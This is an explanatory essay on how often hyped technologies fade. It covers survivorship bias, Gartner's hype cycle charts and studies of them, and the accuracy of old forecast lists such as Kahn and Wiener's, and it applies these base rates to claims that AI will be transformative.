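# How often hyped technologies fade, and what that implies for claims that AI will be transformative

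## What is a base rate of faded technologies, and why does it matter for claims about AI?

Investors, journalists and inventors have promoted many technologies as world-changing. Some, such as the railways and the internet, did change the world, but others fell far short of their promoters' claims. The base rate of faded technologies is the share that fell short. It matters for claims about artificial intelligence (AI) because people who expect AI to transform the economy often cite past technologies as evidence, and almost all the technologies they cite were successes.

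Railways and the internet each had a speculative boom that ended in a crash, and both still changed the world. The usual argument is that AI has attracted similar investment, so it will change the world too, whether or not its investors get their money back.

Railways and the web both survived investment crashes. In the 1840s Britain's Parliament authorised many new railway lines, and railway investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. After a gold-reserve crisis at the Bank of England, disappointing profits and some fraud, investment halved and unemployment doubled. Larger companies bought the failed ones for very little, and the trains kept running. The United States had a railway crash in 1873; Fortune (2026) reports that by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies paid dividends.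 The Nasdaq, a share index made up mostly of technology companies, had lost 78% of its peak value by October 2002, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence*. Most internet companies went under, but the web survived.

Commentators again compared AI with past bubbles when AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. By the figures in Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), Nvidia had dropped 48% from its high, compared with 62% in 2000. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argued that AI can thrive even while many of the companies that finance it falter. Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) argued that only a fool would have predicted in 1847 that nobody would need railways in the 1850s, and that it would be about as shortsighted to predict now that nobody will need AI services in the 2030s. The investor Dowd, in *Investment Bubbles Are A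 Feature Of Capitalism, Not A Bug*, described a "reliable pattern" in which mania, overinvestment and collapse leave cheap infrastructure for the next wave of growth. He cited the US railroads, the electric utilities of the 1920s and the fibre-optic networks of the dot-com years. Carlota Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* influenced much of this writing. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* interprets her as saying that the bubbles around the railways, electricity and the automobile were necessary to the revolutions that followed.

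Two cases like these are enough to show that a crash in share prices doesn't mean a technology is worthless, but they don't show that a technology which has crashed will recover. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to look at everything that boomed and crashed. The list of railways, electricity, cars and the internet was made by starting from what matters today and looking back to see how it began. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) mentions two other booms that ended in busts, British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, which rarely turn up in articles about AI. The Economist concludes that AI "might well follow suit" after the railways, but notes in the same article that much of what Japanese electronics firms built in the 1980s never served any useful function.

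### Counting the forgotten cases

The success rate of hyped technologies can look very different depending on which cases are counted. Suppose newspapers call ten technologies revolutionary, investors rush to invest in them, and share prices collapse. Two of the ten go on to reshape the economy, while the other eight dwindle until, forty years later, only specialists can name them. Someone who estimates the success rate from the examples that come to mind will think of only the two successes and get 100%, instead of the 20% they would get by counting all ten.

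Both of the great successes in this story did crash first, so it is true that every success had a crash. That puts the chance of a crash among the successes at 100%. But a forecaster looking at a crash needs to know the chance of success among the technologies that crashed, which is 20%. The argument from the railways supplies the first number, which is easy to mistake for the second.

A base rate is the share of a defined group of past cases that had a given outcome. Here, two of the ten technologies lasted, so the base rate is 20%. The denominator is the full group, including the failures. Studying only the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias, and it shrinks the denominator from ten to two.

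Hype means public expectations of a technology that run well ahead of what anyone has shown it can do. Successful technologies can be hyped too, as the railways were. A hyped technology fades if it falls far short of the use or effect its promoters promised, even if people still use it. Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, drew much of the excitement about AI in the 1980s. By 2003 they had shrunk to niche applications and had less impact than the original hype had implied, according to two analysts at the research and advisory firm Gartner (Linden and Fenn, 2003, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*). Expert systems therefore faded, though people went on using them. A technology's name can also disappear while the technology succeeds. Companies that rented out software over a network once called themselves application service providers. That label went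 out of fashion, but the same business flourished as "software as a service". A count based on names would wrongly record it as a failure.

The base rate also depends on which past technologies are counted. The group of past cases with which someone compares a new one is its reference class, and different classes, such as technologies that had a stock-market bubble or technologies that analysts once called promising, give different rates. People disagree about which class suits AI. The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*, for instance, objects that railways, cars and the internet were already proven technologies when their bubbles formed, and that AI is more speculative.

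Whatever the class, the safest way to build it is as a cohort, meaning a group of technologies that somebody fixed at the time when they were promising and that researchers then follow forward, whatever became of them. An old magazine's list of ten breakthroughs to watch will do. Nobody compiling the list knew which entries would survive, so survival can't have influenced who got on it. (Other biases can. The compiler may have liked gadgets.)

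Even with a cohort, some cases have not reached their final outcome when they are counted, a problem called censoring. Suppose three of the eight forgotten technologies are only dormant and could still succeed. The true success rate then lies between two in ten and five in ten. Leaving the three out gives two in seven, about 29%, but that figure assumes dormant technologies will turn out like the settled ones. In 2003, for example, Linden and Fenn classed video on demand as a "ghost" technology, one that worked but had failed to deliver on its promises and was on hold. A count that year would have recorded it as a failure, some years before streaming became an ordinary way to watch television. In the same report, they classed AI as a "phoenix" technology, one that keeps cycling through enthusiasm and disillusionment.

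### The hype cycle

Defenders of a struggling technology can also point to Gartner's hype cycle graph. In 1995, Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn published a report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. She had noticed that interest in a new technology would rise, fall and often disappear, and that the technology would start to come back a year or two later. The system administrator and blogger David Gerard describes an earlier version of the idea. In 1992, Howard Fosdick wrote in *Enterprise Systems Journal* that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is of much use to an IT department, and he included a graph. Fosdick wanted to help his readers distinguish technologies that would fail from those that might not.

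Fenn's curve has five phases, which Gartner still uses with small changes of wording. It begins with an innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, which attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists. At the peak of inflated expectations, a few success stories circulate alongside many failures, and some companies adopt the technology. In the trough of disillusionment, projects fail to deliver, interest falls and weaker suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear, and more firms learn what the technology is good for. At the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption takes off. Linden and Fenn estimate that often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted the technology at the start of the slope, and about 30% at the start of the plateau, where the curve ends.

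Estimates of how long a technology takes to pass through the hype cycle vary widely. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology and one or two decades for a slow one. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, gave 10 to 30 years in an Irish Times interview, *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. The general description in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives "between three and five years". The spread matters because some technologies' outcomes are not yet known, a problem called censoring. A technology that has spent eight years in the trough is long overdue on the shortest of these schedules but still at an early stage on the longest, so an advocate can nearly always find a version on which recovery is still to come.

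The horizontal axis of Gartner's hype cycle is time. The vertical axis used to be labeled "visibility", roughly how much people talk about a technology. Gartner changed the label to "expectations" in 2009 because a technology in the trough can be highly visible through bad press, as CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* explains. Raskino told The Irish Times that "future expected value", meaning what people believe the technology will one day be worth, might be more accurate. None of the three labels is about how well the technology works or how many people use it. Gartner's analysts judge a technology's position together, using signs such as media citations, stock-market activity and client questions.

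The shape itself comes from two simpler curves. One is a wave of excitement that swells and subsides like any fad, and it looks like a bell. The other is the S-curve of a maturing technology, with slow progress at first, then a steep climb, then a levelling off. Call the height of the bell at time t h(t) and the height of the S-curve m(t). The hype cycle is then, more or less, h(t) + m(t). The bell produces the peak, its collapse produces the trough, and the S-curve, arriving late, lifts the line onto the plateau. (It is only "more or less" because Gartner gives no formula, and CIO Wiki points out that the two curves measure different things, which nobody can simply add.)

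The bell does not guarantee the S. If a technology never gets good enough or cheap enough, m(t) stays near zero and the curve rises, falls and then stays flat. Because m(t) is small for every technology in its early years, technologies that will recover look almost the same as those that won't until late in the trough. Being in the trough is therefore very little evidence that a technology will climb out of it. Gerard makes this complaint about advocates of Bitcoin and blockchain, who present each slump as the ordinary dip before the recovery, even though nobody at the bottom of the trough yet has evidence that the technology has any substance.

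Gartner's curve has no branch for technologies that never recover, though Gartner has sometimes acknowledged that they exist. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies "will inevitably progress through the pattern", but several pages later they described the ghosts and also "extinct" technologies, which a competitor overtakes before they reach the plateau. Raskino said that some things never emerge from the trough, and Gartner's 2024 page includes the caveat that "some fall off along the way". The technologies that fall off may well be the majority, since Michael Mullany, who reviewed two decades of the charts, came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle.

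### What "transformative" can mean

A base rate needs a defined outcome as well as a defined group, and claims about AI tend to leave the outcome vague. "AI will be transformative," for example, can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that AI will stay in use, which is all that Hackaday claims for the 2030s. That is a low bar, since people still ride bicycles even though bicycle makers went bust in the 1890s, and nuclear power stations still run.

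A stronger claim is that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Bicycles don't meet this definition. In Dowd's account, the electricity grid had an effect of this size after the crash of 1929, as cheap power changed factories, homes and productivity for the rest of the century.

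The strongest claim is that AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The Economist quotes investors at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital who expect the change to be "as big if not bigger".

Each claim is harder to satisfy than the one before, so each needs its own base rate, which can be no higher than the last. In the hypothetical group of ten, suppose that four of the eight forgotten technologies still have some modest use. Then six in ten stayed in use, two in ten reached the scale of electricity, and none came near the industrial revolution. Evidence that people use AI, pay for it, and keep using it after a market crash would separate it from the four that vanished. It wouldn't show whether AI belongs with the two that reached the scale of electricity or the four that remain in modest use.

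The third rate has another problem. The industrial revolution happened once, and it was a collection of technologies, including steam engines, spinning machines and cheap iron, spread over several generations. For nearly any list of hyped technologies, the count will be zero or close to it. Zero out of ten, or out of a few hundred, shows that the outcome is rare but not how rare. People who make the strong claim for AI will usually answer that AI is unlike everything else on the list. That may be right, but anyone who argues this can no longer use the railways as evidence.

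Whether a technology counts as faded also depends on how much was promised. If AI ended up as economically important as the spreadsheet, it would have lasted and done better than most entries on any list of hyped technologies, but it would count as faded when measured against Sequoia's forecast.

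## What happened to the technologies on Gartner's hype cycle charts?

Gartner has published a hype cycle chart of emerging technologies every year since the mid-1990s. Each chart shows where a few dozen technologies stand between the innovation trigger and the plateau. The old charts are close to a ready-made cohort, since a reader can look up what became of each entry.

People have used the charts to ask how many technologies followed the curve, meaning that excitement about them rose, collapsed and recovered. They have also asked how many came into wide use by any route, and summaries of their work often confuse the two questions. Linden and Fenn described "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging and instant messaging, which people took up within two to four years, without much fanfare and without a peak or a trough. Text messaging therefore didn't follow the curve, but it was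 an enormous success. Even if only a few technologies followed the curve, the rest didn't necessarily fail.

### How many followed the curve

The count that most later writers cite comes from *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures. According to a passage reproduced in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he analysed all seventeen of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 different technologies appeared on them, but only a handful had joined the chart early and then moved along it more or less as the curve predicts. Icon Ventures said that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

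In lines that Gerard quotes, Mullany attributes the curve's good reputation to survivor bias and to hindsight bias, which leads people to unconsciously remember old predictions as more accurate than they were.

Eight years later, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work, using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It concluded that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. This agrees with Mullany that the full cycle is uncommon, but the estimate is much higher than his. A fifth of 200 technologies would be 40, which is several times a handful.

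Some of the gap may come from the extra eight years, in which slow technologies had time to recover, but more of it probably comes from the difference in criteria. Mullany looked for entries that Gartner spotted early and then tracked through the phases in order, which tests Gartner's forecasting as well as the technology. The Economist's journalists seem to have asked only whether the technology went through the ups and downs. Nobody can check this, because they published neither a sample size nor a definition of widespread adoption.

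The two sources even disagree about particular cases. Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the curve. The Economist says cloud computing broke the pattern, rising in "a pretty straight line" without euphoria or a bust, and lists 3D printing among the technologies that crashed and have not come back, at least so far. Each reading is defensible. Engineers use 3D printers to make prototypes and parts, but The Economist was considering the prediction that everyone would own one at home. If two careful readers can classify the same technology differently, the totals need wide margins of error. The Economist quotes Ethan Mollick, of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls this "vibe-based data" about which it is hard to say anything definitive.

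*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's annual reports from 2003 to 2009. On average, the technologies moved 0.23 stages a year. At that speed, a technology would take about 22 years to pass through all five stages of the hype cycle. Most dropped out of the reports before the last stages.

The 22-year figure is extrapolated from seven annual reports, which span only six years. In that time a technology moving at the average speed covers about 1.4 stages, so few of the 46 could have gone from the trigger to the plateau by 2009, even if all of them had been heading there. The study therefore can't show that these technologies would never have completed the cycle, but it does show that they moved far more slowly than Gartner had led its clients to expect. Linden and Fenn's estimate of five to eight years for a normal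 technology implies 0.6 to 1 stage a year, roughly three or four times as fast.

Energy is also a slow industry. Linden and Fenn warned that technologies take longer when they depend on new infrastructure, and gave the example of fuel cells, which need a distribution network. The speed measured for power and utility technologies is probably a poor guide to the speed of software.

Slow progress does not easily explain the dropouts, because a slow technology should stay on the chart until it reaches the end. If most entries left before then, either many had stopped advancing or Gartner removed them for some other reason.

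Dedehayir and Steinert also reviewed other researchers' work on hype and found 23 patterns of expectations over time. The original researchers had called nine of these hype cycles, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four. Four out of 23 is 17%, close to The Economist's fifth, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The 23 were not a random sample, because scholars who study hype choose technologies with interesting histories. It is more useful to compare the nine claimed cases with the four accepted ones, because specialists looking at the same histories disagreed on more than half of the nine.

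Steinert and Larry Leifer had already questioned the model in a 2010 conference paper, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*. Because Steinert co-wrote both papers, the 2016 results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the earlier ones. Dedehayir and Steinert don't conclude that hype is a myth, but suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without having to adopt Gartner's curve.

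A 2013 comparison by Harro van Lente and two colleagues supports the same conclusion. They studied phone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, all of which had been hyped. The shape of the hype varied a lot among the three, and so did each field's ability to cope with the disappointment that followed. Three cases chosen because they were hyped can't give a base rate, but they do cast doubt on a single standard curve. Gene therapy also shows the risk of counting a technology as failed while it is at its low point, because regulators have approved a number of gene therapies since the study came out.

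Defenders of the hype cycle sometimes cite a 2020 study by Jari Kaivo-oja and colleagues, which covers 151 technologies from Gartner's charts. But Gartner's analysts both draw the curve and decide where each technology sits on it. If they expect technologies to move from left to right, they will tend to move them in that direction. Steady movement across the charts would show that the analysts kept updating their placements in the expected order, but not that anybody was using the technology. That requires outside evidence, such as sales or surveys.

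That circularity weakens evidence for the cycle, because Gartner's placements lean towards it from the start. It also makes the evidence against the cycle more convincing, since Mullany found few complete journeys through the cycle even in those placements, as did Dedehayir and Steinert.

According to Linden and Fenn, analysts position technologies on the left-hand side of the chart mainly by the amount of hype, because little else is known about them, and give more weight to maturity and adoption on the right. An entry can't reach the right-hand side without real users, and the failures leave the chart before they get there. Anyone looking at a single chart will therefore see only successes on the slope and the plateau, and may assume that the entries on the left will end up there too. Gerard points out that some entries skipped the early stages. "Smartphone", for example, appeared on the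 slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak on an earlier chart. Gartner added late arrivals like this once they were already succeeding, so a researcher who wanted a proper cohort would count only the technologies that joined at the trigger or the peak.

### How many appeared only once

Mullany found that Gartner listed more than 50 technologies for only a single year, out of more than 200, which is about a quarter. His figures don't support the claim, made in a popular summary of his work, that most technologies on the charts appear once and vanish.

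The size of the charts gives a rough check on how long technologies stayed on them. The 2005 chart had 44 entries, according to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005). If that was typical, the seventeen charts had about 750 entries in total, spread across some 200 technologies, so the average technology stayed for between three and four years. Without the 50 or so that appeared for only one year, the average would be between four and five years.

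These averages are probably too low, and the count of one-year entries may be too high, because Mullany looked only at charts from 2000 to 2016. A technology that first appeared in 2016 could be counted only once, and one that left after the 2000 chart might have been on Gartner's lists for years before that. Unless Mullany set such cases aside, they would look like technologies that came and went in a year.

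The exaggerated version, that most of the technologies faded rather than a quarter, may have grown out of his remark, quoted in The Economist, that "An alarming number of technology trends are flashes in the pan."

Mullany also looked at the technologies that Gartner tracked for several years, and judged that about a fifth of them had failed without coming into wide use. In round numbers, 50 technologies appeared once and 150 appeared for longer, and a fifth of 150 is 30. If every one-year entry later succeeded, 30 of the 200 technologies failed, or 15%. If every one-year entry failed, the total is 80, or 40%. Neither figure counts as failures the technologies that were still unresolved in 2016, such as quantum computing, which Linden and Fenn had already put among the very slow technologies in 2003. The final share of failures could therefore be higher than 40%.

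The difference between 15% and 40% depends entirely on what happened to the technologies that left the chart after a year, and settling it requires knowing why they left.

### Why technologies leave the charts

A technology may disappear from a Gartner chart because Gartner reorganised its lists. The 2005 emerging-technologies chart was one of 68 hype cycle charts, and a technology could come off that one and stay on another. IoT Australia's *What a difference a year makes* (2015) describes how Gartner's hype cycle report on the internet of things, the network of everyday objects that send and receive data, shrank from 110 pages in 2014 to 69 in 2015. Gartner explained that it had removed some technologies that were too narrow or belonged in other areas, and it listed more than 20 that readers could still find on other hype cycles. Someone tracking only the internet of things report would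 have counted those technologies as failures.

Other technologies leave the charts because they have become ordinary. Nobody now lists wireless networking as an emerging technology, since almost every home and office has it. Linden and Fenn call a technology "embedded" when it ceases to exist as a category because other products have taken over its functions. Their example is push technology, which sends information to users without waiting for them to ask. Mullany found another case on the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, which organises software around units that combine data with the operations on it, is now so common that he calls it background noise. Emergent computing, from the same chart, disappeared from public consciousness, but a list that records only departures would not distinguish it from object-oriented programming.

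New names cause the same confusion. "Big data" disappeared from the emerging-technologies chart in 2015, although companies went on collecting and analysing very large sets of data. According to Linden and Fenn, data mining, the search for patterns in such data, was itself a new name that came about in the 1990s, when machine learning, from artificial intelligence, merged with regression models, from statistics. Designswarm's *Ten years of the internet of things through the eyes of Gartner* (2015) notes that the charts from 2005 to 2009 had no entry for the internet of things, though the term already existed and companies were already selling connected gadgets. The charts did include mesh networks, in which devices pass messages along to one another, and RFID, the radio tags that identify objects, which together made up much of what people later called the internet of things.

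Some technologies leave and then return. Fenn had noticed this before she drew the curve, and speech recognition is probably the best example. Gartner's first chart, in 1995, showed it near the plateau, as if it were almost mature. In 2003, Linden and Fenn classed it as a slow technology, the kind that attracts a fascination "far ahead of its real capabilities". They also gave it two positions, on the slope of enlightenment for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. It was still on the chart in 2005. By 2014, according to The Conversation's *Predicting the technology future*, Gartner had it well into the productive phase. Mullany thought it had matured only around 2015, if then, when advances in deep learning brought it close to human accuracy. A researcher checking the 1995 chart would therefore have found a failure on the desktop after ten years but a success after twenty.

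Enthusiasts pictured neighbours using mesh networks to share internet connections, but the technology came back in utility meters. Commenters argued over mesh networks in MetaFilter's *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a forum discussion of Mullany's article. One pointed out that about 64 million smart gas and electricity meters were in operation and that virtually all of them used mesh networking to report to the utility company. The technology is therefore widely used but has faded as a way to share internet connections, so neither "success" nor "failure" fully describes it.

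The forum's commenters had other complaints about Mullany's coding. One thought podcasting was mature and common and couldn't see why he had kept it at an early stage; another guessed it was because nobody had made money from it. Others objected to the "minor success" he gave to HTML5, a version of the language used to write web pages, though one replied that HTML5 was supposed to make web content readable by machines and hadn't done so. The most general complaint was that he was tracking buzzwords, not technologies. Some of these anonymous remarks are grumbles, but the one about buzzwords is right, because anyone who counts entries on Gartner's charts is counting labels.

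Some technologies do leave the charts because they failed. Linden and Fenn mention VoxML, an early language for voice-operated services, which a rival standard overtook, and analogue high-definition television, which gave way to digital. Gerard notes that since at least 2018 Gartner has had a category for technologies that will become "obsolete before plateau". But whether a technology counts as a failure depends on how broadly it is defined. High-definition television survived even though its analogue version failed. A MetaFilter commenter made the same point about the entry for desktop Linux in business. Linux never took off as a replacement for Windows in offices, but it runs on a large share of the world's phones.

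### How labels change the count

The way Gartner divides technologies into entries can change the failure rate even if the technologies themselves fare no differently. Suppose a chart has ten entries, of which four succeed and six fail, for a failure rate of 60%. If Gartner splits one of the successes into three narrower entries that all succeed, six of the twelve entries fail and the rate drops to 50%. If it instead splits one of the failures into three entries that all fail, eight of the twelve fail and the rate rises to 67%. Linden and Fenn describe real splits of this kind, such as the division of grid computing (pooling many computers to work on one task) into commercial grids and scientific grids.

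Mergers can have a larger effect. Suppose machine learning and regression models had each had an entry that disappeared when the two merged into data mining. Counting by name would give two failures and one success, while counting by function would give no failures, because both ideas survived as part of data mining.

Splitting is probably not random, either. When a field attracts a lot of attention, vendors look for names of their own and analysts look for finer distinctions, so the number of labels grows. Linden and Fenn's short report alone mentions artificial intelligence, expert systems, genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic, intelligent agents and machine learning. A boom in one field can therefore fill several places on a chart, and when the boom ends, several entries fall together. Because the 200-odd technologies in Mullany's count are not independent cases, a rate based on them is less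 certain than the number suggests.

Out-Law News's account of the 2005 chart names thirteen of its 44 entries: digital paper, internet calls between users' own computers, podcasting, grid computing, corporate blogging, desktop search, XBRL (a format for company accounts), RSS (a format for following websites), biometrics, carbon nanotubes, speech recognition, service-oriented architecture (a way of building software from reusable services) and RFID. One strict test of success is whether the public or industry at large still uses the technology under its own name. Podcasting, biometrics, speech recognition and RFID pass fairly easily, and the other nine (69%) fail.

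A lenient coder might count a technology as a success if its idea is still in common use somewhere. Operating systems now include desktop search, regulators collect accounts in XBRL, podcasts reach listeners through RSS, and e-readers have screens that resemble paper. Cloud companies spread work over many machines, as the promoters of grid computing wanted to. By this standard perhaps only carbon nanotubes failed, which would make the failure rate 8%. The Economist also mentions carbon nanotubes as a technology whose moment passed.

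Those thirteen technologies aren't a fair sample, since a journalist chose them from the chart for being interesting. Even with the same facts about each one, the failure rate can be 8% or 69%, depending on the rule for counting failures. A less extreme rule gives a rate in between, but unless whoever classifies the technologies publishes their rule, readers can't tell how much of the result depends on it.

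### How many never came into wide use

The Economist also estimates that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment do not rise again. This is more useful to a forecaster than its figure of one-fifth. Together, the two figures put limits on the share of listed technologies that never came into wide use.

One-fifth of all the technologies completed the cycle, meaning that they entered the trough and recovered. Six-tenths of the technologies that entered the trough never recovered, so the fifth that completed the cycle make up the other four-tenths of trough entrants. Half of all the technologies therefore entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5), and three in ten entered it and never recovered (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

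| Path | Out of every 100 technologies | Came into wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trough and recovered | 20 | Yes |
| Entered the trough and stayed there | 30 | No |
| Never entered the trough | 50 | Unknown for each: anywhere from none to all 50 |

The Economist doesn't say how many of the other 50 came into wide use. It says that "lots" of technology does so without the rollercoaster ride, and gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples. If all 50 did, only the 30 stuck in the trough never came into wide use, and if none did, 80 never did. The share that was never widely used is therefore between 30% and 80%.

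The true figure must be some way below 80%, because "lots of technologies" can't mean none. It is probably above 30%, because some of Mullany's one-year entries surely failed without ever attracting enough attention to cause disappointment. If the 50 percentage points in between split evenly, the figure would be 55%, but The Economist's article doesn't give enough information to work out the split.

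The calculation works only if both figures describe the same group of technologies, and they may not. The Economist gives the figure of a fifth for "breakthrough technologies" and six in ten for "all the forms of tech" that fall into the trough. The different wording could reflect different groups, or only a writer's wish to avoid repetition. If the groups differ, we can't work out T or the lower limit of 30%. The upper limit would still hold because it depends only on the figure of a fifth, and the six in ten would still hold for technologies that fall into the trough.

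The calculation also assumes every technology that recovers from the trough becomes widely used. If some recover but settle in a small niche, more than half of the group must have entered the trough to produce the same 20 full successes, and the share never widely used is above 30%. The true figure would still lie inside the range.

The range of 30% to 80% takes the published figures at face value, but those figures are rounded. "Maybe a fifth" could mean anything from 15% to 25%, and "six in ten" anything from 55% to 65%. Over those intervals, the lower limit varies from 18% to 46% and the upper limit from 75% to 85%, so the range should be wider than 30% to 80%.

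The last complication is that some of the technologies that had not risen by 2024 may do so later, as speech recognition and gene therapy did. The Economist allows for this when it says that certain technologies have not come back "or at least not yet". If Dedehayir and Steinert's speed of 0.23 stages a year held more generally, a single stage would take over four years, and a technology that fell into the trough in 2021 would barely have had time to get out. If a quarter of those now stuck eventually recovered, the six in ten would become 45%, and the 30 out of every 100 would become 22 or 23.

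Mullany's figures are compatible with this. The technologies he counted as dead made up between 15% and 40% of the total in 2016, excluding any still undecided, which overlaps with the lower part of The Economist's range. But both sources use the same charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate lists. Both also cover only the technologies Gartner chose to include. *Worth Reading* (2020) summarises another of Mullany's lessons, that nobody noticed some major technologies even while they were becoming mainstream, so the success rate of listed technologies isn't the success rate of new technology in general.

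For a technology that has already crashed, the relevant estimate is the six in ten, because the range from 30% to 80% includes technologies that never crashed. On The Economist's count, a listed technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of coming out, or somewhat more after allowing for late recoveries. Recovery is therefore a real possibility, but far from the near-certainty that a struggling technology's advocates often imply.

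A technology can also come out of the trough without becoming nearly as important as the railways. Gartner's curve stops when about 30% of a technology's target audience has adopted it, and that audience may be small. Linden and Fenn wrote that the final height of the plateau depends on whether a technology has broad uses or benefits only a niche market. A system for managing call centres, for example, could reach the plateau and remain unknown outside them.

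## Do other lists of promising technologies show similar failure rates?

Gartner's charts reflect the choices of one firm's analysts. Futurists, business journalists, magazine editors and medical scientists have also drawn up lists of promising technologies, and researchers have checked what became of the entries on several of these lists. On most of those, more than half the entries fell short. The failure rates range from about 40% to 99%, though, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers counted.

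### What to settle before counting

An old list of promising technologies includes those that later failed, so following it forward avoids survivorship bias. But a researcher who already knows the outcomes can, perhaps without noticing, choose a definition of success or a cutoff date that gives the answer they expected. To prevent this, before looking up any outcomes, they should establish who chose the entries, what counts as success and how long to allow for it.

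The fax machine shows that whether a technology counts as a failure can depend on when someone checks. In 1968 Xerox, Magnavox, Litton and other companies were competing to sell machines that sent documents by telephone. One executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 units in a few years. At the time, businesses were using only 4,000 for correspondence. The machines were expensive and very slow, and few companies wanted them. By 1987 they were much cheaper and faster, and sales that year came to nearly 300,000. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars tells this story in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, and the LessWrong post *quote dump for megamistakes* reproduces the passage. A researcher would have recorded a failure in 1975 and a success in 1990, and today would find that email has replaced most fax machines.

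The definition of success needs the same care. What people promised about fax machines in 1968 could reasonably be judged by whether the machines came into use, or by whether companies sold 500,000 of them within a few years. By 1987 fax machines had come into use, but sales had not grown that quickly.

Failure rates also depend on who chose the entries. A futurist whose job is to stretch executives' imaginations will include more speculative ideas than a trade journalist writing about next year's products, and so will be wrong more often, even if the two are equally good judges of technology.

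Most of the researchers whose work follows chose their success rules afterwards, when the outcomes were already clear.

### Predictions that a technology would exist

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000* with his colleague Anthony Wiener. The book made Kahn the leading figure in professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century, from uses for lasers to human hibernation.

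Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains the method. Each judge independently marked every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still happen, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one where the judge couldn't see what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 were.

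That rule is stricter than it looks. If seven judges think a forecast has come true and give it a 2, but the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. It would pass only if one of the seven gave it a 1 instead. The rule probably lowered the pass rate of vague forecasts most, since the judges disagreed most about those. One was "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which could mean many things.

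Muehlhauser notes that averaging marks of this kind is technically improper, but he guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. A second grading gives him some support. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same 100 forecasts alone and judged that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses as successes would cut the failure rate on this list from 51% to 26%.

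The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. They gave the lowest to cheap defences against ballistic missiles, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener had listed hibernation twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, so one failed idea counted as two failures, much as overlapping labels do on Gartner's charts.

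Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that for each innovation somebody responsible could argue that it had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This might mean only that they gave most entries a decent chance, say 65–90%. Muehlhauser thinks they meant something stronger, because the book also has a shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to chances between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the shorter one, each of the 100 entries must have had a chance above 83%, and only about half as many came true as the two men expected. (They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it's possible to be too hard on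 them.)

Even so, the 45% figure is hard to interpret because, as Muehlhauser points out, there is no baseline, such as a poll of experts from the time, to show how surprising each forecast was. By 1967 the spread of computers through business was a fairly safe prediction, unlike hibernation. A list with enough safe predictions could score 90% without telling readers anything new.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, which included defence, health, aerospace and materials, according to a Bell Labs abstract of the study. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other group did better than about half. Since 45% of all the forecasts were correct, the other eight groups averaged about 41% if all nine were the same size, or about 36% if computers and communication made up 20 of the 100 forecasts.

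Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing capability had been rising and costs falling for some time, so forecasters could extend the trend. Fye (2013) also found that forecasts about computers, and about autonomous or robotic technologies, were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from the data. In the same study, forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it, so a missed deadline does not necessarily mean that the event will still happen later.

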